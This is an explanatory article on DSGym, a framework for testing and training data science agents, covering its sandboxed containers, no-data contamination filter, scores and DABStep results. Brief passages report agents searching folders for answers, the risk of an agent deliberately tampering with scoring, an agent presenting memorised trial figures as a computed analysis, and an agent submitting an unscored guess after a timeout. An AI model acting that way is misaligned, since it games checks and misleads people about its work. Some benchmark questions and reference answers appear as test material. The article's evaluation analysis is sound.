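# DSGym: Together AI's framework for evaluating and training data science agents

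## What DSGym is and what it was built to fix

DSGym is an open software framework for testing and training data science agents. A data science agent is a language model that answers a question about data, or builds a predictive model, by writing code, running it and reading the output over several turns. The framework supplies the data files, an isolated place for the code to run and a way to score the result. It comes with 1,086 tasks, most of them cleaned-up versions of tasks from earlier tests. It also records each attempt, and good attempts can serve as training examples for another model.

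Nie, Wang and colleagues presented the framework in *DSGym* on 22 January 2026. The nine authors work at Stanford University, Together AI, Duke University and Harvard University. Fan Nie, Junlin Wang and Harper Hua contributed equally, and Nie and James Zou, both at Stanford, are the contacts for the work. The group published its code on GitHub and its tasks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Together AI announced the framework on its website on 26 January.

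The work also appeared at two machine-learning conferences in 2026, under slightly different titles. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the title was *DSGym: A Standardized and Holistic Framework for Advancing Data Science Agents*. The poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) replaced "Advancing" with "Evaluating and Training". ICML does not accept papers already published in another conference's proceedings, so the ICLR version was most likely a workshop paper.

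Together AI, one of the institutions behind DSGym, has a commercial interest in how open-weight models compare with closed ones. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, are available only as a service. Customers pay Together AI to run or fine-tune open models, or to rent chips, so the company earns more when open models do well. SiliconANGLE's *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud* (2026) put its value at $8.3 billion in July 2026. In *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026), the company argues that open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi have closed the quality gap with closed ones, and that businesses building on open models routinely pay 6 to 20 times less. Nie and colleagues tested DeepSeek and Kimi models against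 closed models, and they chose a small open-weight model for their training demonstration. Together AI's interest is no reason to reject the results, and others can use the public code to rerun the tests.

### Two kinds of task

For one question in the suite, the agent must find which variable in a file of countries correlates most strongly with their happiness scores. It must use the Pearson coefficient *r*, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns of figures follow a straight line. An agent would typically load the file, print the column names, compute *r* between the happiness score and every other numerical column, and pick the column with the largest *r*, ignoring the sign. It would then report the column's name and whether the correlation is positive or negative.

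The reference answer is "Happiness Rank, negative". The happiest country has rank 1, so the rank number falls as the score rises. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, instead chose economy (GDP per capita), positive. It left out the rank column because the rank derives from the score. Many analysts would do the same, since a rank computed from the score explains nothing about happiness. But the question specified all other numerical variables, and Nie and colleagues count the answer as a failure to follow instructions.

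A data analysis task in DSGym is a question about supplied data files that has one checkable answer. The agent may use any valid method, from a simple average to a regression or a causal model. The scoring program compares only the final answer with the reference, allowing a slight numerical tolerance.

In a data prediction task, the agent trains a model on one dataset and predicts the hidden values of another. The best-known example in the suite is the *Titanic* competition. The agent receives a training file that gives passengers' details, such as age and ticket class, and whether they survived. A test file lists other passengers without the survival column. The agent fits a model to the training file and writes out a prediction for every passenger in the test file. The score is a metric fixed in advance, in this case the share of correct predictions. Other competitions use other metrics,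 such as the typical size of the error when the hidden value is a price.

An agent is done with the happiness question once it has the correct answer, but it can nearly always improve its *Titanic* predictions, so it has to judge when to stop. If it stops at the first file with the right format, it will have finished the task but done it badly.

Both kinds require the agent to run code on real files. Nie and colleagues left out text-only questions and tasks whose main product is a chart. They also limited the suite to the phase of research where someone already has a hypothesis or question and needs evidence from data.

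### Kaggle and its leaderboards

All the prediction tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. A company or research group publishes a dataset and keeps some of the answers hidden. Participants upload predictions, and Kaggle scores each upload and ranks the teams on a leaderboard.

Most Kaggle competitions have two leaderboards, each based on a different part of the hidden answers. Participants can see their public leaderboard scores while the competition is open. Their private leaderboard scores stay secret until the deadline and decide the final ranking. A team that uploads many versions and keeps the one with the best public score is partly selecting for luck, and the private scores reveal this. Nie and colleagues report private scores for their own collection of Kaggle competitions. They chose only competitions that still accept late uploads, so that Kaggle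 itself could score the agents' files.

Kaggle also awards medals, which are much harder to earn in large competitions than in small ones because the thresholds depend on the number of teams. In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 10 percent earn at least bronze, the top 5 percent at least silver and the top 14 teams gold. In a competition with fewer than 250 teams, the top 40 percent earn at least bronze.

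### The faults in earlier tests

Researchers had already built many tests for data science agents before DSGym. Nie and colleagues' first criticism is that these tests differ in task wording, scoring and the software available to the agent. A team that wants to try one model on four tests has to set up four systems, and if another team sets them up differently, the two teams' results may differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Some tests also contained clear errors, such as a reference answer that lacked one of the values required by the question. DSGym puts every task into a common format and runs it through the same software, with one default agent program for all models.

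Incompatible formats slow researchers down, but a more serious problem is that high scores on earlier tests may not reflect skill at data analysis. When DSGym's authors withheld the data files from three of these tests, models still answered a substantial share of the questions correctly. The models may have seen the questions and answers in their training text, or guessed the results from general knowledge. The authors therefore removed the questions that most of their trial models could answer without the files.

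The DSGym paper also criticises earlier tests for relying heavily on general statistics, such as averages, totals and small fitted models. Few require an agent to understand a science's vocabulary, use its specialised code libraries or open its file formats, such as the .h5ad files in which biologists store measurements of gene activity in single cells. A high score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent could help in a laboratory. To address this, DSGym includes DSBio, a set of 90 bioinformatics questions derived from published studies.

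DSBio only partly fixes this last fault. Nie and colleagues call bioinformatics a pilot domain and leave geoscience, computational chemistry and economics for later. A few of the Kaggle competitions involve other sciences, such as one on the magnetic interactions between atoms in a molecule and one on earthquakes. But these test whether an agent can predict well, which it can do with little understanding of the chemistry or geology.

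### What the suite contains

Nie and colleagues report 972 data analysis tasks and 114 data prediction tasks. Readers can infer how the 972 are divided from the accuracy figures published for each set of questions.

| Task set | Kind | Tasks | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRData | analysis | 251 | statistical and causal reasoning over tables |
| DABStep-easy | analysis | 72 | simpler questions about financial data |
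| DABStep-hard | analysis | 378 | financial questions that need many steps and several files |
| DAEval | analysis | 181 | short, general questions about a data file |
| DSBio | analysis | 90 | bioinformatics questions from published studies |
| DSPredict-Easy | prediction | 38 | introductory Kaggle competitions |
| DSPredict-Hard | prediction | 54 | harder Kaggle competitions, from 2017 onward |
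| MLEBench-Lite | prediction | 22 | Kaggle competitions from an earlier test, MLE-bench |

The counts for the analysis sets add up to exactly 972, so the division is probably right. On QRData, the published score of 60.16 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, at its highest reasoning setting, corresponds to 151 correct answers out of 251, while the 60.24 percent for the older GPT-4o corresponds to 153 out of 254. The authors seem to have scored some models on a version with three more questions, which hardly affects the scores.

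The new material, DSBio and the two DSPredict sets, makes up 182 tasks, about a sixth of the total. DABStep-hard supplies 39 percent of the 972 analysis questions. An average over all of those questions would depend heavily on how well a model handles one collection of financial files, so it helps that the DSGym paper reports each set separately.

The sizes also determine how much a score can tell. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

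√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and in about 95 cases out of 100 the measured score will lie within two standard errors of the accuracy that the model would show over an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points on the 378 questions of DABStep-hard and 5.3 points on the 90 questions of DSBio. A DSBio score of 50 percent is thus compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 39 to 61 percent. The same formula applies to the share of competitions in which an agent wins a medal, and with only 22 competitions in MLEBench-Lite the standard error can exceed 10 points.

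The standard error formula treats questions as independent, but many DSBio questions share a dataset, and an agent that misreads the dataset may get several of them wrong. The real uncertainty is then larger than the formula suggests. However, when two models answer the same questions, comparing their results question by question can detect a smaller difference than their separate standard errors suggest. The formula is also unreliable at the extremes. A model that wins no medals has a computed standard error of zero, even though its true medal rate is still uncertain.

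The published scores cover only models from 2024 and 2025. The newest is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, so the results are for an earlier generation of models than those in use at the end of 2026.

### The claim about a small model

To show that DSGym can train agents as well as test them, Nie and colleagues used it to produce 2,000 example solutions. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by training it further to reproduce these examples. The model has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Qwen3-Coder, another open-weight model in their comparison, has 480 billion.

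In the January 2026 abstract, the authors state that the resulting model, Qwen3-4B-DSGym-SFT-2k, outperforms GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI released in 2024, on standardized analysis benchmarks. Together AI advertised the model as state of the art among open-source models. In the abstract for the ICLR and ICML versions, the authors replaced the GPT-4o comparison with the claim that the 2,000 examples substantially improve a 4-billion-parameter model.

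## How an agent works on a task inside DSGym

DSGym uses a common task format and shared software so that different models answer the same questions under the same conditions. Otherwise, a comparison between a small fine-tuned model and GPT-4o would mean little.

### The task object

DSGym represents every task as a *task object* with four parts, (D, P, M, Z). D is the data files, P is the prompt, which contains the question and any background, and M is the metric used to score the answer. Z is metadata, such as the task's field and keywords for the skills involved. Researchers can use the keywords to compare a model's results on, say, outlier detection with its results on correlations.

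One DAEval question uses a list of *Titanic* passengers that is missing some ages and most cabin numbers. The agent must delete every row without a cabin number and replace missing ages with the median age. It then reports how many rows remain and the median it used. The table compares this question with Kaggle's *Titanic* competition.

| Part | Question about passengers' ages | *Titanic* competition |
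|---|---|---|
| Data files (D) | one passenger list | a training file and a test file |
| Prompt (P) | the question, the rule for each column and the answer format | the competition's description, the file locations and instructions for the predictions |
| Metric (M) | match with the reference answer: 204 rows, median age 36.0 | share of passengers predicted correctly |
| Metadata (Z) | data analysis, data preprocessing, hard | data prediction, machine learning, DSPredict-Easy |

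### One attempt from start to finish

DSGym runs the agent's code in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files, libraries and resource limits. Before the agent starts on the ages question, a central manager container starts a fresh worker container for the attempt. The manager gives the worker read-only access to the passenger list and a separate folder where the agent can save files.

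Each worker runs its own Jupyter kernel. Jupyter is a widely used notebook program in which analysts write code in short pieces and see each piece's output before writing the next. The kernel executes the code and keeps the variables in memory between pieces. The manager passes the agent's code to this kernel.

A scaffold is the program around a language model that sets its prompt, runs its code and returns the results. DSGym's default scaffold resembles CodeAct, a design proposed by Xingyao Wang and colleagues in 2024, in which the agent acts by writing executable code. In many other designs, the agent can only pick from a fixed list of commands, such as "open file" or "filter rows". Writing code lets it combine operations, loop over columns and call any installed library.

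The scaffold starts by sending the model two messages. The first contains the same general instructions for every analysis task, which are to explore the data, split the problem into steps, run one step at a time and answer only when there is enough evidence. The second contains the question, the answer format, and the description and location of the files. It also lists useful Python libraries, such as pandas for handling tables and DoWhy for causal analysis.

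The agent then works in turns, writing its reasoning and a block of Python code in each one. The scaffold runs the code and returns the output, including any error message, in a block reserved for output. The agent's instructions prohibit it from writing in this block itself. This matters because a language model can easily produce plausible output for code that never ran.

The model next receives the whole history of the attempt and writes another turn. If *a*ₜ is what the agent writes in turn *t* and *o*ₜ is the output that comes back, its next turn is

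*a*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(P, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

where *f* is the language model and P is the prompt. The history grows with every turn, and a model can read only a limited amount of text, so an agent that prints an entire table wastes space. For the Kaggle tasks, Nie and colleagues explicitly instruct agents to keep their printouts concise.

A few lines of Python cover all the calculations that the ages question needs:

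```python
import pandas as pd
passengers = pd.read_csv("titanic.csv")
kept = passengers.dropna(subset=["Cabin"])
print(len(kept), kept["Age"].median())   # 204 36.0
print(passengers["Age"].median())        # 28.0
```

An agent would normally spread this work over several turns. It might count the missing values, delete the rows without a cabin number, compute the median of the remaining ages, and then submit 204 and 36.0 in the required format.

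Qwen3-Coder 480B reported the right number of rows but gave the median as 28.0, because it computed the median before deleting any rows. Nie and colleagues classify this as a failure to follow instructions, since they think the deletion has to come first. But the task specifies "the median age of all passengers", and 28.0 is the median for everyone in the file. Interpreting the task this way seems at least as natural as the interpretation behind the reference answer. The attempt still counts as wrong under exact-match scoring, with no partial credit for the correct row count.

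An attempt at an analysis question ends when the agent submits an answer. In a prediction task, the agent must save its predictions as a file named submission.csv in a fixed folder, check the file's format and finish with a short summary, which does not affect the score. In both cases, DSGym takes the answer or file out of the worker and scores it in a new process. It also keeps the trajectory, a full record of the agent's reasoning, code, outputs and final answer.

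### What the environment guards against

The kernel's memory spares the agent from repeating slow steps. One of the DSBio datasets covers 51,367 cells and 35,477 genes, a grid of about 1.8 billion possible values. Without persistent memory, the agent would have to reload such a file every turn and would lose any predictive model it had trained. The drawback, familiar to notebook users, is that a change in an early step carries over to every later step. If an agent fills in the missing ages and doesn't account for this later, it will compute its statistics on an altered column.

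Read-only access to the data keeps such mistakes from spreading to other attempts. Several DAEval questions use the same passenger list, and one asks for the skewness of the fares, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is. If an agent working on the ages question deleted the rows without cabin numbers and saved the result over the original file, an agent that later worked on the fares question would compute the skewness from 204 passengers instead of 891. Its answer would be wrong even if its method was right. In DSGym, the first agent can save an altered copy in its own folder but can't change the original.

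Because each attempt gets a new worker, an agent cannot find files from an earlier attempt, which might include the answer. This precaution is reasonable because agents do search their surroundings. In one of the trials where Nie and colleagues withheld the data, the agent listed the contents of its working folder and searched the subfolders for data files, but found only code. Isolation also lets users run hundreds of attempts in parallel without a crash in one affecting the rest.

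Scoring in a separate, clean process prevents the agent's code from interfering with the result. If the scoring program ran in the same kernel, an agent could change the score by accident, for example by redefining a function that the program also uses. It could also do so on purpose, which would be a particular danger when developers use the scores to train a model. Separate scoring cannot correct a doubtful reference answer, as in the ages question, or distinguish an answer that the agent computed from one that it remembered.

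As a last safeguard, DSGym can start workers from different container images, which are templates that determine what software a worker contains. The manager picks the image for each task. An agent needs special libraries to open a biologist's .h5ad file but not to open a passenger list. Such libraries often depend on particular versions of other libraries, so one installation for all fields would be hard to maintain. In the published tests, agents could not install libraries beyond those in the image, which contributed to some failures on the Kaggle tasks.

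### The settings behind the published scores

Nie and colleagues ran all models at temperature 0. A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the temperature controls how often it picks a fragment other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, which makes repeated attempts more alike but not necessarily identical. Small rounding differences on a server can change which fragment is most likely, and one changed fragment can lead to different code. The DSGym paper gives a single score for each model and task set, so readers cannot tell how much the scores would vary over repeated runs.

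They also switched off all optional tools. DSGym includes a web search tool as an example, but an agent might use it to find a published solution to an old Kaggle competition. Without search, an agent cannot look up the documentation of an unfamiliar library, as a human analyst would, so the scores reflect what a model already knows about the software as well as its skill at analysis.

Agents could not use plots either. The scaffold returns only text, and Nie and colleagues instruct agents to rely on printed summaries and statistics. Human analysts often plot data first, because a chart can reveal an outlier or a curved relationship that an average hides. Some of the models in the comparison can read images, but the published scores don't measure that ability.

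OpenAI lets users set how much GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 reason before they respond. Nie and colleagues used the medium setting for GPT-5 and several settings for GPT-5.1, from none to high. They report the GPT-5.1 results separately for each setting, so anyone comparing GPT-5.1 with another model has to specify the setting.

In the Kaggle tests, each agent had 10 hours in total and 2 hours for each piece of code, according to the announcement by Nie and colleagues on Together AI's website. DSGym users can set their own limits on time, memory and processors for each container. Neither the paper nor the announcement specifies the hardware used for the published scores. A team that keeps the same time limits on different hardware may get different results, especially in competitions with images or audio, where a graphics processor can train a network many times faster than an ordinary processor.

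A time limit can also lead an agent to answer an analysis question incorrectly. For one DSBio question, GPT-5.1 had to find which of the 2,000 most variable genes differed most in activity between donors. It tried to fit a separate statistical model for each gene, but the computation ran out of time. Instead of trying a faster method, the agent submitted the first gene on its list, for which it had computed no score, and the answer was wrong. The reference solution computed the necessary variances directly and finished within the limit. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to poor planning and weak statistical knowledge, and note that the fitted models might have given a wrong answer even with more time.

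### Adding tasks, tools, metrics and scaffolds

Nie and colleagues want DSGym to grow over time, since fixed tests lose their value as models improve or memorise the answers. They built it from separate parts so that a user can replace one without rewriting the others.

To add a set of questions, a user writes each one as a task object in JSON. DSGym groups tasks that share a field and scoring method into a dataset, which it can then run like any existing one. Questions from a new field may also require the user to supply a new container image, such as one with libraries for reading seismic records for geology questions. Most of the work is probably in writing questions with dependable answers.

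A tool in DSGym is a Python function that the agent can call from its own code. For example, a user could register a function that looks up a protein in a public database, and the agent would call it like any other function. The function runs inside the worker's kernel, so the agent can use its result as a variable in further analysis. Adding a tool doesn't change the rest of the system.

A new metric is a scoring script, and the task object can hold its settings, such as how far a number may deviate from the reference. Scoring must still be deterministic so that different teams get the same result from the same answer. Nie and colleagues therefore exclude open-ended questions with several valid answers, although they suggest that a carefully controlled language model might one day judge them.

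Users can also replace the scaffold. The default one wraps a language model in a simple interface that takes the history of the attempt and returns the next piece of reasoning and code. Nie and colleagues label the block containing the program "code" in their description of the interface but "python" in their published prompts, so anyone writing a replacement should check which label the software uses.

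DSGym is easy to change, so two teams can report scores that are hard to compare because they used different questions, libraries or prompts. The QRData scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o already seem to come from slightly different sets of questions. A score is therefore much more useful when it is reported with the version of the tasks, the container image and the scaffold.

### What a fixed scaffold hides

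The default scaffold makes the published comparison fairer because almost all the models received the same instructions, worked in the same loop and had the same libraries. Differences between their scores therefore cannot come from one team's better prompt. The exception is Datamind-7B, a small data-analysis model from another research group, which ran with its developers' own prompt.

But the same conditions favor some models over others. Developers train their models on particular formats for calling tools and running code, and a model that has seen something close to DSGym's format will have an easier time with it. A score therefore measures a model together with a scaffold. A different scaffold may change some models' scores more than others, and two models with similar scores could swap ranks.

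Research outside DSGym also suggests that the choice of scaffold matters. *DSBC* (2025), a test of data science agents, compared Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini under three approaches. The first gave the model carefully chosen background information but no worked examples. The second added a multi-step procedure, and the third used an existing agent program called SmolAgent. Performance varied by approach as well as by model.

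In their review of earlier agents, Nie and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends heavily on how a system structures iteration and reasoning. They contrast agents that follow a single line of work with AIDE, a scaffold that arranges possible solutions in a tree. AIDE can develop several solutions, return to an earlier one when a line of work fails, and keep improving the best. Some other scaffolds check each intermediate result and revise the plan until the check succeeds. DSGym's default scaffold does none of this automatically, so the agent goes back or checks its work only if the model initiates this.

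This probably matters most in the Kaggle competitions, where the agent has to judge when its predictions are good enough. Nie and colleagues instruct agents to try several kinds of models, tune their settings and test them on held-back data when simple methods aren't enough. But the loop doesn't require an agent to use its full 10 hours. A scaffold that kept prompting the agent for better solutions until the time ran out might get higher scores from the same models. The published tables don't show how much higher, because no model in them ran under two different scaffolds.

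The fixed scaffold may also favour the 4-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues trained. They trained the model on examples from agents working in the default scaffold, so, unlike GPT-4o, it had practised the exact format used in the tests.

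## Removing questions that can be answered without the data

Running every model in the same scaffold makes scores comparable, but a model may still answer correctly from memory or by guessing, without using the data. Nie and colleagues tested for this by giving agents questions without the accompanying data files. They used QRData, DAEval and DiscoveryBench, which asks agents to derive findings from research datasets.

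Without the files, accuracy fell by an average of 40.5 percent on QRData, 44.4 percent on DiscoveryBench and 86.8 percent on DAEval. Nie and colleagues do not say in their text whether these are relative drops or percentage points, but relative drops fit better. Most large models score around 90 percent on DAEval with the files, so a fall of 86.8 points would leave them close to zero, yet the researchers describe the remaining accuracy as substantial. If the drops are relative, a model that scores 90 percent on DAEval with the files would score about 12 percent without them, and one that scores 60 percent on QRData would fall to about 36 percent.

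The answer format probably explains much of the difference between QRData and DAEval. Many QRData questions are multiple-choice, so a model will often pick the right option without seeing the file. DAEval usually asks for computed values that are very hard to guess, such as the 204 rows and median age of 36.0 in the *Titanic* question.

In their announcement, Nie and colleagues made a broader claim, that "most models can answer data science questions without examining the data", and attributed this to memorisation. Their results don't support such a general claim, since without the data the models lost at least two fifths of their accuracy on every test and most of it on DAEval. They also refer in the announcement to "a non-trivial fraction" of questions, which is closer to the evidence. In the paper, they mention general knowledge and pattern matching as possible causes alongside memorisation.

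### A guess and a recollection

Two QRData questions illustrate the difference between these causes. One comes with a file called smoking.csv and asks whether the variable "smoke" is numerical or categorical. Without running any code, the agent reasoned that a column with this name usually records whether someone smokes, and it correctly answered "categorical". But the column could also have held the number of cigarettes a person smokes per day, which would make it numerical, so confirming the answer requires checking the file.

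The other question asks which group in a trial had a higher percentage of patients free of pain 24 hours after acupuncture. The agent recognised the trial as a standard example from introductory statistics. It searched for data files, found none, and typed the results into its code from memory: 10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group. The code converted these to 23.26 percent and 4.35 percent, and the agent answered "treatment group".

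Nie and colleagues attribute the correct answer to contamination, meaning that the model's training text included the question or its source. The exact patient counts are much stronger evidence for this than the answer itself, since anyone might guess that the treated patients did better. The trajectory contains working code, genuine output and a sensible comparison, and lacks only the step that reads the data, so a reader who skimmed it could easily mistake it for a real analysis.

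### Manual review and the no-data filter

Nie and colleagues filtered the existing questions in two stages. They first reviewed every question by hand and removed those that were ambiguous, impossible to score or inconsistent with their reference answers. One QRData question asked which of two causal relationships was more likely, but both options read "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain". A DAEval question about vaccination rates asked for a yes-or-no verdict and a *p*-value, but its reference answer contained only the verdict.

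DSGym repaired questions whose only fault was their wording or format. It corrected typographical errors and made the rounding instructions match the reference answers. Without matching instructions, an agent could do the analysis correctly and still fail because it reported two decimal places instead of three.

The researchers then gave the remaining questions to five frontier models without the data files. They classed a question as shortcut-solvable and excluded it if at least three of the five models answered it correctly.

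The published scores imply that 251 QRData questions and 181 DAEval questions remained. Xiao Liu and colleagues released QRData in 2024 with 411 questions, and Xueyu Hu and colleagues released DAEval in the same year with 257. If Nie and colleagues started from those versions, they removed 160 questions from QRData (39 percent) and 76 from DAEval (30 percent) across both stages.

Nie and colleagues seem to have removed nothing from DABStep, the collection of financial questions. All the DABStep scores from their own runs correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 72 easy and 378 hard questions. *StateGuard* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long data analyses, gives the same sizes for the full benchmark. Nie and colleagues also call the filtered sets "QRData-Verified" and "DAEval-Verified" but leave DABStep's name unchanged. DABStep's makers withhold the reference answers,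 so checking them by hand would have been difficult. The announcement nevertheless lists DABStep among the refined datasets.

### How well the exclusion rule works

The three-out-of-five rule will exclude some questions because the models guessed well. If each model independently has a probability *p* of guessing the right answer, the probability that at least three of five succeed is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

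For a question with three options, *p* is 1/3 and the result is 51/243, or 21 percent. It is 10 percent with four options and 50 percent with two, as in the question about smoking.

Real models don't guess independently, because developers train them on much of the same text. If all five always picked the same option, the chance of exclusion would rise to 33 percent with three options and 25 percent with four. Luck may therefore explain many of the removals from QRData.

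Removing questions that the models answered by lucky guesses does little harm beyond making the test smaller. Keeping a question that should be excluded is worse. If only one or two of the five models have memorised an answer, the question stays in the set and gives those models an advantage. A model released after the filtering may also have memorised answers that none of the five had. DSGym's users would have to repeat the filtering with newer models to find these questions.

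Nie and colleagues also measured how the filter changed scores when agents did have the data. They compared each model's accuracy on the QRData questions that had passed manual review, before and after removing the shortcut-solvable ones. Every model's accuracy fell, by up to about 21 percent in relative terms. The authors conclude that shortcuts accounted for a non-trivial part of the earlier scores.

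The drop is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that a model's accuracy is *A* before filtering, that the filter removes a share *r* of the questions, and that the model had answered a share *E* of the removed questions correctly. Its accuracy afterwards is

(*A* − *rE*)/(1 − *r*)

This is lower than *A* whenever *E* is higher than *A*, which happens if the model answered the excluded questions correctly more often than questions overall, for whatever reason. A question whose answer agrees with common sense is probably easy both with and without its file. Removing such questions would lower the score even of a model that had analysed every file properly.

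The same arithmetic may explain why smaller open-weight models had the largest drops, although the small model trained for the paper dropped less. Suppose the filter removes a quarter of the questions. A strong model that scored 65 percent overall and 90 percent on the removed questions would fall to 57 percent, a relative drop of 13 percent. A weak model that scored 50 percent overall and 80 percent on the removed questions would fall to 40 percent, a relative drop of 20 percent. The weak model drops more because the removed questions made up more of its correct answers, which would be true even if neither model had used a shortcut.

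Changing the data would be a more direct test. If someone swapped the results of the two groups in the acupuncture file, an agent that read the file would change its answer, while one that relied on memory would not.

### Scores on general analysis

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Nie and colleagues measured for ten models from 2024 and 2025. The words in brackets are the reasoning settings.

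| Model | QRData | DABStep-easy | DABStep-hard | DAEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4 | 83.3 | 37.0 | 91.7 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 63.7 | 77.8 | 28.8 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 61.8 | 75.0 | 28.3 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.4 | 76.4 | 22.0 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 54.7 | 75.0 | 14.3 | 90.6 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 60.2 | 73.6 | 13.2 | 89.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.0 | 70.8 | 7.9 | 84.5 |
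| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 73.6 | 7.4 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.3 | 58.3 | 2.9 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.0 | 47.2 | 2.4 | 50.6 |

The large models now score about the same on DAEval. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, beat GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting, but by only five questions out of 181. On QRData, most of the large models scored between 54 and 64 percent, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the order of the top few means little.

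The same models' scores differ much more on the hard DABStep questions. GPT-4o almost matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on QRData and DAEval, but it answered only 28 of the 378 hard DABStep questions correctly, while Claude answered 140. More reasoning barely helped GPT-5.1, which rose from 11.9 percent with no reasoning to 13.2 percent at the high setting. Its predecessor, GPT-5, scored 28.3 percent at the medium setting.

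To find out why agents fail, Nie and colleagues examined failed attempts by four models. For each model, they drew 50 failures at random from QRData and DAEval and assigned each a main cause. The possible causes were:

- a statistical knowledge error, such as using the wrong method or misinterpreting a result
- a planning error, such as dividing the problem badly or choosing an unsuitable approach
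- an instruction-following error, where the agent ignored a requirement or the answer format
- a coding error, such as a bug or faulty syntax
- a domain-grounding error, where the agent misunderstood the concepts, data structures or tools of a specialist field.

Most failures came from errors in statistical knowledge and planning. This finding applies to QRData much more than to DAEval, because the models had far fewer failures on DAEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, for example, correspond to 97 failures on QRData and 15 on DAEval, so a random sample of 50 would include about 43 from QRData. The analysis also left out DABStep, where the same models failed most often.

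### Disputable reference answers

Some recorded failures depend on a reference answer that a competent analyst could reject. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 failed the happiness question because it left out the rank column.

The rank derives from the score, so anyone who knows that the file has a rank column can give the reference answer, "Happiness Rank, negative", without opening the file. That makes it an odd question to keep in a suite meant to require real use of the data. Nie and colleagues could have fixed it during the manual review by telling agents to leave out the rank or by stating that it counts.

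The question about the median age of *Titanic* passengers also remained after the review, although its wording allows two answers. Such questions matter most when scores are high. Kimi K2's score on DAEval corresponds to only 13 wrong answers, so a few disputable reference answers could account for much of the gap to 100 percent. They also affect the failure analysis, since the authors classed both cases as instruction-following errors.

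### Why the hard DABStep questions are hard

Adyen, a payments company, built DABStep with Hugging Face. The data include about 138,000 anonymised card transactions, a table of fee rules and written documentation. The easy questions need little knowledge of the payments business, but most of the hard ones require an agent to work out which fees apply.

Suppose an agent has to calculate the total fees a merchant paid in one month. For every transaction, it must find the fee rules that match the card scheme, the type of merchant, the countries involved and several other fields, then apply each matching rule's formula and add up the results. An empty field in DABStep's fee table means that the rule applies to every value, whereas in most databases it means that the value is unknown. An agent that misses this convention will discard rules that apply, but its code will run without an error and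 return a plausible amount.

Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, tested how much depends on knowing such conventions by giving agents the same database in four setups. In the first, agents saw only the tables and column names. In the second, they also had tools for looking up documentation, but every entry was blank. In the third, the prompt included the full manual. In the fourth, agents could look up definitions and formulas one at a time in a "data contract", a structured file Ye had written from the manual. The table gives accuracy on hard questions in percent.

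| Model | Tables only | Blank documentation | Manual in prompt | Data contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9 | 19.3 | 22.9 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6 | 22.6 | 42.9 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9 | 38.0 | 23.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 77.4 |

Because Adyen withholds the reference answers, Ye reconstructed them from answers that the official grader had marked correct. This gave usable answers for 332 of the 378 hard questions. Ye then submitted two sets of GLM's answers for official grading and found that the reconstruction had overstated accuracy by about 3 to 6 points. That error is far too small to explain the gain from the data contract.

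How the rules were presented mattered as much as access to them. GPT-5.6 Sol included all the necessary fee conditions in its database queries only 4 percent of the time when the whole manual was in its prompt, but 98 percent of the time when it could look up each rule separately. Claude Sonnet 5 gained almost nothing from the pasted manual, and its score of 23.8 percent is well below the 37.0 percent the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored in DSGym. The two tests differ in their instructions, tools and grading, so the scores don't show that the newer model is worse.

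GPT-5.6 Sol answered more than a third of the hard questions without seeing the manual. It may have inferred the rules from the tables, or it may have learned them in training, since the manual is public. A version of DSGym's no-data test that withheld only the manual's text could not show which explanation is right either.

Some questions remained difficult even when the rules were easy to find. Ye identified 176 hard questions that the contract's formulas could answer directly, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 94.9 percent of them right. Another 148 questions required a further step, such as working out the effect of a hypothetical change or finding the best of several options, and the model got 56.1 percent of those right.

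### DABStep results in late 2026

Specialised systems now score far above the models in the DSGym paper. Ye reports that the two best entries on DABStep's validated leaderboard scored 89.95 and 87.57 percent on the hard questions. MotherDuck, a cloud database company, scored higher with a system that stores written guidance beside the data. Using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the system answered 418 of 419 held-out questions correctly.

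These systems succeed largely because they were prepared for this benchmark. The developers of the top leaderboard entry wrote helper functions and checked them against DABStep's reference answers, which the rules allow. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) describes an agent for the data company Snowflake that an automatic optimiser improved in a similar way. The optimiser replaced a short database procedure with a much larger Python program that had 14 modes for different calculations. The agent could then answer a complex fee question with a single call, and it scored 286 out of 300 on a pool of DABStep questions. The optimiser had apparently used the same pool, so the score does not measure performance on new questions.

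Preparation works well here because many DABStep questions share the same form. The benchmark's makers produced its 450 questions by varying the merchants, months and other details in a smaller set. Ye counted 113 distinct forms of question, 12 of which make up half of the benchmark. A held-out question may therefore be identical to one the developers have already seen, except for the merchant's name. DSGym's filter does not prevent this, because a prepared system does use the data files.

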